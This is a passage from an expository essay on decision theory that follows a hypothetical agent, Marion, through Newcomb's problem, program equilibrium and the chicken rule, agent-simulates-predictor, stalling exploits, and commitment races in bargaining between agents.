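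2. She could also compute before acting, so we add every way of doing that. She is unsure about these options too, because she may not know how long a computation will take or whether her calculator can manage it.
3. She could reduce this new uncertainty, for example by buying a book of algorithms, so we add those options. They bring further uncertainty, and we repeat the step.

Lipman looks for a set of options that already contains every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about those options, so that another round would leave it unchanged. All the finite rounds together usually don't produce such a set. For example, a plan might start with a computation from the first round, continue with one from the second, and so on for as long as it runs. No finite round contains the whole plan, so it is a new option even after all of them. Lipman therefore continues transfinitely, taking everything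 from the finite rounds as a new starting point and adding more rounds. He limits how much a single computation can reveal, which also limits how many rounds any one plan can draw on. A long enough sequence of rounds therefore includes every possible plan, and another round adds nothing.

At that point the agent's options include every way of thinking harder, and no higher rule remains for choosing between them. The agent picks the option it perceives as best. It doesn't have to think through the rounds itself, because they are part of how the economist describes its choice.

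This answer takes a lot for granted. Lipman starts from how the options look to the agent and doesn't explain how they come to look that way. He assumes that adding options to the description leaves the agent's view of the earlier ones unchanged, and he proves that a complete set exists without showing how to construct it. The set may include plans that compute forever. Lipman allows these partly because the halting problem makes it unreasonable to assume the agent can tell which plans will stop. He adds that no plan can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that same plan.

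Marion's loop could therefore look like her best option, in which case she would choose it and never act. If she has to act without computing, she takes whatever looks best at first sight. That may be box B, which gets her the million, or both boxes, which gets her $1,000. In Lipman's model, she has chosen the perceived best option either way. He shows that a regress of rules doesn't make her choice incoherent, but he doesn't try to give her a reason to prefer box B, since his aim was to model agents whose view of their options may be badly mistaken.

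### Agents who are not alike

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky describes an agent who cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma only with an agent who will cooperate if and only if she does. If both agents follow this rule, each has to know how the other's decision depends on her own, which in turn depends on the other's. They can end this regress if each expects the other to reason about the same problem in the same way and reach the same conclusion. They then cooperate, because mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. Yudkowsky left open what to do when there are many agents with different options.

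*AI cooperation in practice* (2010) offers an answer for two agents with different designs. It considers two programs that each search for a proof that both will return the same value. A program returns 1, for cooperation, if it finds a proof, and 0 if it reaches its search limit without finding one. The two may use different proof systems and different limits on proof length, so neither can assume that the other is its copy. The post gives a tentative proof, based on Löb's theorem, that both return 1.

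Cooper and colleagues provide programs for more than two players that are certain to stop simulating one another, even if the players have different options and payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* constructs programs that terminate with more than two players when each player also has private information. These programs let many unlike agents take one another's decisions into account without reasoning forever.

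These methods don't determine which outcome the agents should aim for. Suppose Ana and Ben submit programs that share a source of randomness, and the lowest average payoff that either can force on the other is 1.5. By Cooper and colleagues' theorem, any combination of average payoffs that they could produce together can then come from some pair of programs in equilibrium, provided each gets more than 1.5. That includes 3 for Ana and 2 for Ben, the reverse, and 2.5 each. The theorem doesn't help them if Ana writes her program for the first of these and Ben writes his for the second. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* proves that several mechanisms can sustain cooperation, but notes that the existence of a cooperative equilibrium doesn't settle whether a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, will recognise or select it.

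The Prisoner's Dilemma is easier in this respect because mutual cooperation stands out as the outcome to aim for. This helps explain why several kinds of FairBot cooperate with one another in Oesterheld's note on compatibility, even though their designers had no agreement. But the standard for a good partner is still partly informal. Oesterheld tells Filan that researchers want programs to tolerate harmless differences in each other's design, but nobody has formally defined this. He also says it is unclear how severely a program should treat a partner that cooperates only 95 percent of the time.

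## Will the agent stand by the fallback once it knows what it will do?

A well-chosen designated act is no use to Marion if she drops it as soon as she has settled on it. Suppose her first two clauses have failed to halt and she has fallen back on box B. She can now reason as follows:

1. I am going to take only box B.
2. The predictor forecasts me correctly, so box B is full.
3. With box B full, taking both boxes would pay $1,001,000 and taking only box B would pay $1,000,000.
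4. I ought to perform the act that pays most, given what I now know.
5. I am still free to take both boxes.

If all five premises hold, Marion takes both boxes, which makes premise 1 false. A predictor who foresees her change of mind leaves box B empty. Once she works that out, she takes only box B under her second clause, and her reasoning starts to loop again. In the terms used for Death in Damascus, falling back on box B isn't ratifiable.

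A second fallback doesn't help. Suppose Marion adds a fourth clause, under which she takes only box B anyway if the third clause leads back into the loop. Once she settles on box B under that clause, she again knows what she will do, and the same five premises apply. Adding more clauses fails in the same way, because whichever clause comes last, she knows what she will do under it and can infer what is in the box.

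She has to reject one of the premises. In the comments on her post, Slimepriestess suggests that Marion "can't then decide to two-box", which denies premise 5. She also suggests that Marion stops trying to predict the predictor and so never reaches premise 2. Functional and updateless decision theories instead reject premise 4.

### Judging the rule instead of the act

Premise 4 has Marion judge each act separately, when she performs it. A defender of the fallback can say that she should instead judge the rule that produces her acts. If the predictor is accurate, a rule of standing by box B earns her $1,000,000, and a rule of switching at the last moment earns her $1,000. She can accept that box B is full and that switching would get her another $1,000, and still take only box B.

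*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) describes an agent that considers each output it might give when it receives an input. For each one, it estimates how the programs that make up its world would run if it gave that output, and it chooses the output with the highest expected utility. It never explicitly revises its beliefs in response to the input. Suppose Marion reasons this way, and her input is "you have settled on box B, so it is full". If her program's output for that input were "take both", a predictor who had examined the program would have foreseen it and left the box empty. She therefore sticks to box B, and would do so even if the box were glass and she could see the million.

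Marion knows that her program outputs "only box B", so when she asks what would follow from "take both", she is supposing that the program returns something it doesn't. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to work out the probabilities of outcomes under a mathematically false supposition. They themselves treat this as the main open question for functional decision theory. Schwarz suggests a simpler supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem", which isn't contradictory because it could be true of some possible agent.

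A causal decision theorist answers that a good rule can prescribe a bad act. The predictor has already acted, so nothing Marion does now affects what is in the box. Someone who could see inside it would advise her to take both boxes, whatever it held. If people who take one box end up richer, that is because the predictor pays people to be irrational. Yudkowsky's essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* distinguishes this position from a weaker one, that taking both boxes is reasonable but happens to lose. He thinks an agent that predictably loses should stop calling its choice reasonable.

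The two sides agree about the payoffs but disagree about what Marion is choosing, so neither can refute the other by pointing to the payoffs. But an agent adopts a fallback rule before needing it, and it would be odd to adopt one for its results and then ignore those results when the time came to use it. Premise 4 is therefore harder to defend for an agent that already accepts a fallback rule than for one that doesn't.

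### Binding the agent in advance

Marion could also make premise 5 false. She might hand the choice to a trustee with instructions to collect only box B, or have someone bolt the transparent box to the table. Her thoughts about the extra $1,000 would then make no difference.

A bound agent can keep reasoning as long as the reasoning can't change the act. Suppose Marion is a program whose last line returns "only box B". She may prove before reaching that line that the box is full, and the proof is harmless as long as no line of the program uses it. If she can edit her own code, the binding has to cover the editing too. A person's private resolution is weaker than either arrangement. A person who can revoke it at will isn't bound by it and needs some other reason to keep it.

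A penalty works differently, by making premise 3 false. Suppose Marion has signed a contract to pay $2,000 if she takes both boxes. If box B is full, she gets $999,000 by taking both and $1,000,000 by taking only box B. If box B is empty, taking both costs her $1,000 overall, and taking only box B costs her nothing. Taking only box B is now the best response to either forecast, so if Marion gives her best response, her reasoning doesn't loop and she doesn't need a fallback.

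Slimepriestess's remark that Marion can't decide to take both boxes describes neither arrangement. The post's reason is that Marion has already worked out that she can't outwit the predictor. That shows she would gain nothing by being the kind of agent that switches, but she could still switch, since the post describes no mechanism that would stop her. As an argument about what she has reason to do, the remark is another way of rejecting premise 4.

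Causal decision theorists accept binding if it happens early enough. If Marion binds herself to box B before the forecast, she causes the predictor to expect one box. This raises her payoff from $1,000 to $1,000,000, so binding is worth any price below $999,000. After the forecast, binding only loses her $1,000. Marion turns to her fallback while she is deliberating, when the boxes are already in front of her. That is too late by causal standards, so the whole rule, including the ban on reopening the question, must have been in force before the forecast. The causal theorist will add that binding herself shows only that it is sometimes worth paying to lose a choice, not that taking one box is rational.

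### Keeping the agent from inferring its own act

Knowing its act too early can harm an agent that reasons by proof, even when nobody is offering it an extra $1,000. This is a problem for Premise 1, which looks like the safest premise because people usually know what they have decided.

Vladimir Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, writes Newcomb's problem as a short program. Let A be the agent's act, 1 for taking only box B and 2 for taking both, and let U be the payoff. One can prove from the program alone that "if A = 1, then U = 1,000,000" and "if A = 2, then U = 1,000", whatever the agent's own code is, so long as it halts with one of the two answers. An agent that finds these two proofs takes one box. But if the agent takes both, "if A = 1, then U = 0" is also true, because its first part is false. An agent that found a proof of this claim first would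 conclude that taking only box B would yield nothing and so take both boxes, which makes the claim true. Such a proof is spurious, meaning that it assigns a payoff to an act only by relying on the fact that the agent won't perform it.

The remedy borrows the act of defiance from Turing's argument about the halting problem. In Nesov's diagonal step, the agent treats its own proof system as the predictor to be defied. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, sets out the resulting program, which consults an oracle that can say at once whether any statement has a proof in a formal system S:

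1. For each possible act, ask whether S proves that the agent won't perform it. If so, perform that act immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each act, find a payoff that S proves would follow from it.
3. Perform the act with the highest of these payoffs.

Slepnev calls the first step playing chicken with the universe, and others call it the chicken rule. If S is sound, the rule never fires. If S proved that the agent won't take only box B, the agent would take only box B, and S would have proved something false, which a sound system can't do. S can't prove that the agent *will* take only box B either, because that would also prove that the agent won't take both.

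If S can't prove what the agent will do, it can't produce spurious proofs either. Suppose S proved both "if A = 1, then U = 0" and the correct claim, "if A = 1, then U = 1,000,000". Together they would imply that A isn't 1, and the rule would fire. So step 2 finds only the correct payoffs, and the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

Nesov calls this the countable version. No real agent has such an oracle, so he also gives a finite version for an agent that goes through proofs in order of length. Let L be a length that covers the proofs of the two correct claims, and let N be the number of steps the agent needs to check every proof up to that length. The agent will have decided within N steps, so it has to stay ignorant of its own act only for that long. Before deciding, it runs its proof system for a set number of steps, and if it reaches a conclusion about its own act, it does something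 that contradicts that conclusion.

That number has to be larger than N to exclude spurious proofs. If a spurious proof about box B appeared within the first N steps, the agent could combine it with the correct proof to get a proof, a little longer than 2L, that it won't take only box B. Nesov therefore chooses a threshold M high enough to cover proofs of that length. M may have to be far larger than N, because the number of texts to check grows exponentially with their length. If the system is sound, the diagonal step can't fire within M steps, so no spurious proof appears within the first N.

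A commenter, endoself, pointed out that the method could be circular. The threshold is part of the agent's code, so raising it could lengthen proofs about the agent, which would raise L and require a still higher threshold. Nesov conceded that this could happen. The method needs a value of L that remains an upper bound after the threshold is raised. Newcomb's problem meets this condition because the two correct proofs don't refer to the agent's code.

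Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, asks whether an agent could manage without the rule. In his model, the agent has an oracle and tests possible payoffs for each act in a fixed order, keeping the first one it can prove. If it is choosing between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill, and first tests "pays $5" for the five and "pays nothing" for the ten, it takes the five, by the same argument from Löb's theorem that applies to the agent in Demski and Garrabrant's survey. Benson-Tilsen proves that a search order guarantees the best available result if and only if it begins, for every act, with a payoff at least as high as any that could occur. This order has the same effect as the chicken rule, because an act that the agent could prove it won't perform would look best.

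He isn't happy with the result. The agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it isn't clear that it would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. For an agent that reasons with probabilities, the natural counterpart of the rule is to immediately perform any act it assigns a probability of zero. In one framework, this rule might only raise the act's probability to an infinitesimal.

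The chicken rule removes premise 1 for Marion, at least within S. She takes only box B, but she could not prove beforehand that she would, so she had not proved that the box was full. But the rule also makes her fallback redundant, because an agent that compares the two conditional payoffs chooses only box B directly and never enters a loop.

Marion can also lose her ignorance by coming to believe that S is sound. Anyone who believes this can use the argument above to work out what she will do, so Marion could use it to recover premise 1. She could apply the chicken rule to a stronger system that includes the belief, but then she would have to avoid asking whether that system was sound. Fortunately for her, a predictor may use the same argument. A comment in *Newcomb's paradox assumes the halting problem is decidable* notes that a predictor may fully understand an agent that defies its forecasts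 and still be unable to state what the agent will do. Marion defies only her own proof system, so a predictor who trusts that system can state a correct forecast.

The causal decision theorist isn't persuaded, for a simpler reason. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whether box B is full or empty, so Marion doesn't need to know which it is, and the case for taking both doesn't depend on premises 1 and 2. The proofs in step 2 don't help either. A causal theorist wants to know what taking both boxes would bring about, and she can't learn that from a logical conditional like "If A = 2, then U = 1,000", even though it is true.

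### When a more powerful agent does worse

In 2010 Gary Drescher proposed the agent-simulates-predictor problem, a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent misses out on the million dollars because it knows too much. The predictor has limited computing power but can still reason about the agent's program. The agent has enough power to run the predictor's whole calculation before it chooses.

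*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, a forum post based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's, gives a formal version. One party has stronger axioms, those of ZFC, a standard foundation for mathematics. The other has greater powers of deduction but uses a weaker system, which consists of Peano arithmetic and every true statement that all numbers have some property, where a program could check the property for any single number. Searching this system for proofs requires a more powerful oracle than searching ZFC does.

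| Agent | Predictor | Agent's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger axioms, weaker oracle | Weaker axioms, stronger oracle | Only box B | $1,000,000 |
| Weaker axioms, stronger oracle | Stronger axioms, weaker oracle | Both boxes | $1,000 |

In the first row, the agent can't calculate the forecast, but ZFC proves that the forecast will match whatever the agent does. It can therefore prove that taking one box pays a million, and it can't prove that any act pays more. In the second row, the agent can settle what the predictor has done, and its power defeats it:

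1. If the predictor has filled box B, the agent can prove this, so it can prove that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. It takes both.
2. If the predictor has left the box empty, the agent can prove that too, and it takes both for $1,000.
3. The predictor can prove steps 1 and 2. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes, and leaves box B empty.

The forecast is correct, and the agent calculates correctly. It loses because it treats the forecast as a settled fact it can look up, and so sees no connection between the forecast and its own choice. This happens with oracles as well as limited searches, so faster computers alone would not prevent it.

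The same thing can happen in bargaining. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a game in which a human and an agent that can fully simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives what they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The agent's best response to a 9 is 1, so a human who knows about the simulation can write 9 and take nine-tenths of the money.

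In *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem*, the forum writer Chris_Leong doubts that the agent's loss counts against it. He argues that Newcomb's problem is fair because the payoff depends only on what the agent decides, not how it decides. In agent simulates predictor, the method matters because the predictor can reliably forecast only agents with simple enough algorithms. This complaint is reasonable for a single encounter but weaker if the two parties meet repeatedly, since the predictor could then learn what the agent does from its record without following its code. Real forecasters are also limited, and a theory that works only with unlimited ones would have few uses.

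Nesov's proposed repair applies the diagonal step to the predictor. He assumes that the predictor looks for a proof that the agent takes only box B, fills the box if it finds one, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent then adopts the rule that it takes both boxes if it discovers within its first M steps of reasoning that box B is full. If the predictor's proofs are sound, the agent can't discover this within M steps, because it would then take both boxes, and box B is full only if the agent takes just that box. It may still discover in that time that *if* it takes only box B, the box is full, and it can act on that. An agent that decides so early might be simple enough for the weak predictor to follow.

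The rule is Marion's first clause with a limit added. Without the limit, following the clause kept her reasoning in a loop. In the proof-search version of Newcomb's problem, limiting her search let a sufficiently powerful predictor prove that she would take one box.

Wei Dai objected that if the predictor fills the box, writing out its calculation proves that it does, so an agent that lists all proofs up to a sufficient length must find that proof. He couldn't see how the diagonal step would prevent this, except by causing the predictor not to fill the box. Nesov replied that the agent stops long before that length, because M is tiny compared with what the agent could do, and the agent decides as soon as it finds the conditional proof. This answers the objection only if the agent finds the conditional proof before it could finish simulating the predictor, which Nesov hadn't shown. He listed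 proving that both parties settle on one box as an open problem.

Dai's other objection was that the agent needs to know which parts of the world to keep unpredictable to itself. He called this potentially "show-stopping". Nesov answered that he wasn't offering a complete decision procedure. He suggested that an agent should perhaps avoid predicting many kinds of events outright, while still working out how they depend on its own act. He thought this might even be what it means to control an event. The suggestion is more attractive for the contents of box B than for the weather, which an agent has every reason to predict outright, so the agent would need some way to tell the two kinds of events apart.

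Later attempts listed in LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* include Abram Demski's "Policy Selection Solves Most Problems" and Diffractor's "Asymptotic Decision Theory". In policy selection, an agent chooses its policy early in its reasoning and keeps to it after learning more. The agent has to choose early enough for a weak predictor to follow its reasoning, but late enough to have established that the predictor's forecasts are reliable. With proof searches, both conditions may never hold at once. An agent that learns gradually from similar cases has a better chance, because it can come to trust the predictor's record before it can reproduce the predictor's calculation.

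### Is it better not to look?

Slimepriestess argues that the third clause works partly because Marion decides to stop predicting the predictor. Multicore described the same decision as a loss, because the predictor can still foresee Marion but Marion can no longer foresee the predictor. The agent-simulates-predictor problem partly supports Slimepriestess. When an agent can learn the forecast only by running a long simulation, not running it keeps the agent simple enough for a weak predictor to predict. The agent can then get $1,000,000, whereas one that learns the forecast gets $1,000.

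But Marion's temptation doesn't depend on a simulation. She can infer "box B is full" from "I will take only box B" using only the predictor's accuracy, which she knows about from the start. To avoid the conclusion, she would have to refuse to put two simple beliefs together. That would hide the temptation, as we can see by asking what she would do if someone else uncovered it.

Suppose that, after she has settled on box B, a stranger looks inside and truthfully tells her what is there. If she was keeping to box B only because she didn't know what was in it, she goes back to the first two clauses of her rule, and no forecast of her act can be correct. If she judges her rule as a whole, or has bound herself, she still takes box B.

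## Can others exploit a fallback they know about?

An agent that sticks to its fallback is easy to predict. This helps Marion in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor only wants to forecast her correctly. But others may want to gain at her expense. If they know her rule, they can cause the loop on purpose, set the terms she will fall back on, or commit first so that she gives way.

### Stalling until the time runs out

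The Prisoner's Dilemma program described earlier, which we can call the simulator, simulates its opponent for up to a million steps and performs its designated act if it gets no result. An opponent that defects at once gains nothing, because the simulator copies the defection and both get 1. But if the opponent counts to a million and one before it defects, the simulator runs out of steps before reaching the defection and has to perform its designated act.

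| Designated act | Simulator's payoff against a staller | Staller's payoff | Two simulators, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

If the simulator cooperates with probability *c* when its time runs out, its average payoff is 1 − *c* against a staller and 1 + *c* against another simulator. If a share *s* of its opponents are stallers, its overall average is 1 + *c*(1 − 2*s*). The best designated act is therefore cooperation if fewer than half of its opponents stall and defection if more than half do, and randomizing between the two is never better than both.

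The share of stallers probably won't stay fixed, though. A player who expects to meet a simulator averages 1 + 2*c* by stalling and only 1 + *c* by submitting another simulator. She could also submit a program that cooperates at once. The simulator would copy it, and each player would get 2. That beats stalling if *c* is below 1/2, but she gets 0 if her opponent always defects. If the designated act is defection, nobody gains by stalling, but two simulators fail to cooperate because neither will answer first. A program that searches for proofs and defects by default is also safe against opponents it can't analyse, but it misses some chances to cooperate.

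Raising the limit doesn't help if the staller can read it in the simulator's code, because the staller can always count one step further. Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* describes a similar contest between programs that predict and programs that evade prediction as an arms race in computing resources. Whichever side can simulate all its possible opponents always wins. In his software experiments, each side gained resources by winning and gave them up by losing, and over a broad range of settings one side ended up with all the resources.

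People use stalling in arguments too. Baroni and colleagues describe a tactic called stone-walling, which they take from the logicians Dov Gabbay and John Woods. One party asserts a claim and answers every objection by saying that, since the claim is true, the objection must either be false or fail to refute it. This reply fits any objection, so the exchange need never end. In quarrels that end in "dialectical fatigue", when one party gives up, both parties are stone-walling. If one party is known to concede after ten rounds, an opponent prepared to continue for eleven will win, whatever the merits of the claim.

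Many rules for formal debates forbid repetition to guarantee that the debate ends. But a ban on repeating the same words wouldn't catch a stonewaller, who names a different objection in each reply. It also isn't obvious that one should always try to catch stonewallers. Gabbay and Woods (2001) argue in *More on non-cooperation in dialogue logic* that stonewalling dialogues can have legitimate aims.

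Others can exploit a known stopping point even without stalling. In a story by Osvaldo Soriano that Baroni and his co-authors mention, a goalkeeper faces a kicker who has always shot to the right. After one step of reasoning he would dive right, and after two he would dive left, because she will expect him to dive right. If she knows that he always stops after two steps, she shoots right and scores.

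### Raising the fare

In Parfit's hitchhiker, Marion's rule has her pay $100 for a ride out of the desert. Suppose that getting out is worth $10,000 to her and that the trip costs the driver $20. Her rule depends only on how she ranks the outcomes, and she prefers paying any fare below $10,000 to staying in the desert, so she will pay $9,999 as readily as $100. A driver who knows this can charge $9,999, which raises his profit from $80 to $9,979 and cuts her gain from $9,900 to $1.

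Slimepriestess comes close to this problem in the comments on her post, where she describes Marion's choice of box B as "giving into the partial blackmail". The blackmail costs Marion a fixed $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, but in the desert the driver sets the price. Slimepriestess also says that Marion wants to calculate "exactly how extortionary she can be" before the other party stops cooperating. The driver can work out the same limit for Marion from her fallback rule.

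Rules that have nothing to do with loops can have the same fault. Any agent that treats the fare as fixed and would rather pay it than stay in the desert will pay. An agent that compares whole policies can do better, but only if it takes into account how its policy affects the fare the driver chooses.

The driver needs to know roughly what the ride is worth to her. If he asks $12,000, she stays where she is and he earns nothing. But hiding the value may not protect her. Suppose he thinks it equally likely to be $1,000 or $10,000. He can ask just under $1,000 and be sure of a fare, or ask just under $10,000 and average about $5,000. The higher price earns him more on average, so he asks for it and leaves half of his travellers behind.

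This is close to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. An online entry on the game gives the example of a car buyer whose refusal to pay more than $5,300 seems credible. The seller is then like someone offered $1 out of $10. People in experiments don't follow Marion's rule. They almost always accept $5 out of $10, and the lower the offer, the more often they refuse it.

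### Committing first

The car buyer benefits from appearing unable to change their offer. The standard model of this is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Player 1 goes straight | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose player 1 in a game of Chicken tries to predict player 2 and choose her best response, but swerves if her reasoning doesn't end. Two players like this both swerve and get 2 each. If player 2 throws his steering wheel out of the window, player 1's reasoning ends because she can see that he will go straight. She then does best by swerving, so she gets 1 and he gets 3. He could get the same result by keeping her reasoning from ending and going straight, since her fallback is also to swerve. Changing the fallback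 to "go straight" is much riskier than defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because two players who both do it crash and get 0.

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this gives agents a reason to commit as early as they can, before they have thought enough. His argument is about "consequentialists", which he defines narrowly as agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless their reputation matters enough. Marion gives in like this when she pays $9,999 without caring why the fare is so high.

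Agents learn about one another while they are making choices, and a consequentialist gives way to the commitments it has learned about so far. An agent that refuses to look at the other side's commitment can therefore be first in this race even if it acts later.

If both sides commit without seeing the other's commitment, they may lock in a result that is terrible for both. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial agents that each resolve to punish bullies but define a fair demand by different standards, the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions. For example, suppose Ana and Ben are dividing $100, and Ben has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most they could have hoped for, which is $100 for Ana and $50 for Ben, so she gets $66.67 and he gets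 $33.33. If Ana has committed to the second standard and Ben to the first, their demands add up to $116.67, and each regards the other as the bully.

Kokotajlo offers no proofs, calls his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held", and isn't certain that the problem is big. He argues that even intelligent agents who foresee the disaster may not avoid it, because each gains by committing sooner, although all would benefit from learning more first. He also argues that the rarity of costly fights among people may not carry over to artificial agents, which could bind themselves simply by altering their code and might care less about their reputations.

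### Is there any hurry?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post whose title refers to artificial superintelligence, argues that an agent can take almost as long as it likes to choose a commitment, provided that it doesn't look at the other side's commitment first. In this view, the agent should then choose terms likely to fit what others choose, with penalties that keep a small misjudgement from becoming a disaster.

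The post's example is a pie that two agents divide. Each commits to take 51 percent, to destroy whatever the other takes beyond 49 percent, and to destroy a further half a percent for every percent by which its own share falls short of 51. Each starts with 50 percent and loses 1 to the first penalty. Under the second penalty, each act of destruction increases the other agent's shortfall, so that agent destroys more in turn. Each agent's final share *x* satisfies *x* = 49 − 0.5(51 − *x*), so *x* = 47. Together they waste 6 percent of the pie but avoid war.

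The second penalty discourages greed. Without it, an agent could demand 70 percent and risk nothing, since it would still get 49 percent from a firm opponent and might get 70 from a weak one. With the penalty, if both agents follow the same rule and one demands 70 percent while the other demands 51, the greedy one gets 28 percent and the other gets 9. An agent that demands *d* percent, where *d* is between 49 and 74.5, gets 98 − *d* percent from an opponent that demands 51. If it demands more than 74.5 percent, it gets 23.5 percent and the opponent gets nothing.

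The post's author later reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might add an exception to its commitment, so that it yields to any opponent that made itself immovable before that opponent could learn about the exception. The exception seems harmless, because it doesn't apply to anyone who became immovable in response to it. But if agents add it, opponents benefit from becoming immovable, at least when they do so without knowing why it works. The author still thought that the penalties might keep a small overlap in demands from escalating.

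One commenter gave a different reason to expect fair results. Refusing an immovable opponent's terms can't change that opponent, but it punishes the earlier decision to become immovable. If unfair players often made themselves immovable, others would grow suspicious of every immovable opponent and refuse their terms. The prospect of refusal deters only players who consider it before they commit.

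DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that agents that judge policies as a whole, like the updateless agents who take one box, don't escape the race either. Such agents can avoid foolish commitments, but if two of them each refuse to use information that would weaken their bargaining position, neither responds to the other's demand, and they are again choosing simultaneously in a game of Chicken. With the payoffs above, a player who thinks the other will swerve with probability *p* expects 3*p* from going straight and 1 + *p* from swerving, so she should go straight if *p* is above 1/2. If each player thinks the other has a 60 percent chance of swerving, both go straight and crash, although each made the better choice given what they believed. DiGiovanni still expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the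 whole, partly because fair demands are less risky, but thinks the usual arguments for this are too confident.

### What can the agent do about it?

A penalty for delay, like the disqualification in the Manifold tournament that Filan recalled, deters stalling if somebody can enforce it. If the simulator's designated act is cooperation, a staller gets 3 instead of 2, so a fine of more than 1 removes the gain. But the referee has to know who caused the delay. If a fine of 1.1 applies to everyone whose time runs out, two honest simulators end up with 0.9 each, which is less than they would get by defecting. Disqualification can even hit the victim, because a program that uses 60 percent of the allowed time stays within the rules but makes an opponent that simulates it twice exceed the limit.

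An agent without a referee can try to assign the blame itself by checking what the opponent was doing when time ran out. It defects if the opponent was only counting to stall, and cooperates if the opponent was simulating the agent. Two simulators then get 2 each, and a staller gets only 1. An opponent can beat this check by simulating the agent to the end and then defecting whatever the result. For the first million steps it looks exactly like an honest simulator, and it gets 3. To catch this, the agent would have to read what the opponent's code does with the result. That is easy for a short program, but no method works for all programs, because a general test of what a program does after a call returns would solve the halting problem.

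Using chance requires less information. An agent could use grounded simulation with ε = 0.1 and defect if its time runs out. If the time limit allows 100 nested runs, two copies of this agent fail to cooperate in only about one game in 20,000. A staller averages 1.2 against the agent, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. The agent averages 0.9 against a staller, close to the 1 it would get by always defecting. Oesterheld's proofs cover grounded simulation without a time limit, but the effect of adding one follows from simple arithmetic. The agent must still allow honest partners enough time, and its random draw must be unpredictable, because an opponent who could foresee it would defect in just those games where the agent was about to cooperate without looking.

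None of this helps Marion with the fare, because the driver isn't stalling. She could refuse to pay more than a set limit, such as $5,000. A driver who knows about the limit and believes it will ask for $5,000, and she gains $5,000 instead of $1. But to choose a good limit, she has to know what the trip costs him. If it costs him $6,000, her limit leaves her in the desert, although a fare of $8,000 would have benefited both. If she adjusts the limit to his costs, he has a reason to exaggerate them. He can also get around the limit by asking for a week of unpaid work on top of the $5,000. And she has to stick to the limit in the desert, even when paying $6,000 would be better than staying.

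With a softer threshold, Marion refuses high fares only some of the time. Suppose she accepts a fare of $8,000 with probability 0.62. The driver's average profit from asking for $8,000 is about $4,950, slightly less than the $4,980 he makes by asking for $5,000. He gains nothing by asking for more, and if he asks for $8,000 anyway, she averages $1,240 instead of the nothing she would get by always refusing. She needs the same information as before, and also a way to convince him that she will really refuse some of the time.

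DiGiovanni calls the general approach the "Fair Policy": make a fair demand, and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. The arithmetic shows that a driver who sets his fare in response to this policy can't profit by demanding more than is fair, but it doesn't show that he will respond to it. Marion has deliberately made her policy independent of his demands, and he may have reasoned the same way and committed to $8,000 before learning anything about her. If so, she either pays more than she thinks is fair or risks being left in the desert. DiGiovanni therefore argues that the policy solves the whole problem only if nearly everyone adopts it or responds to it, and doubts that we can count on either.

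DiGiovanni quotes Yudkowsky's proposal for limiting the damage when two sides disagree about what is fair. Each side first offers the outcome it thinks is fair, such as 100 each, and if the other refuses, goes on to offer 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98, and so on. Each new offer is worse for both, but the side making it loses more. Unless their ideas of fairness are very far apart, the two sides should reach a deal that wastes some value but is better than fighting, and neither side gains by starting from a greedier idea of fairness.

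An opponent can still exploit this procedure by refusing to take part. DiGiovanni imagines an agent that is confident the other side will back down. The agent stays out because it expects that joining would make a damaging fight less likely, and that the other side would then feel safe demanding more. The other side could promise not to raise its demand if the agent joins. But to check that promise, the agent would have to know what the other side would have demanded if the agent had stayed out.
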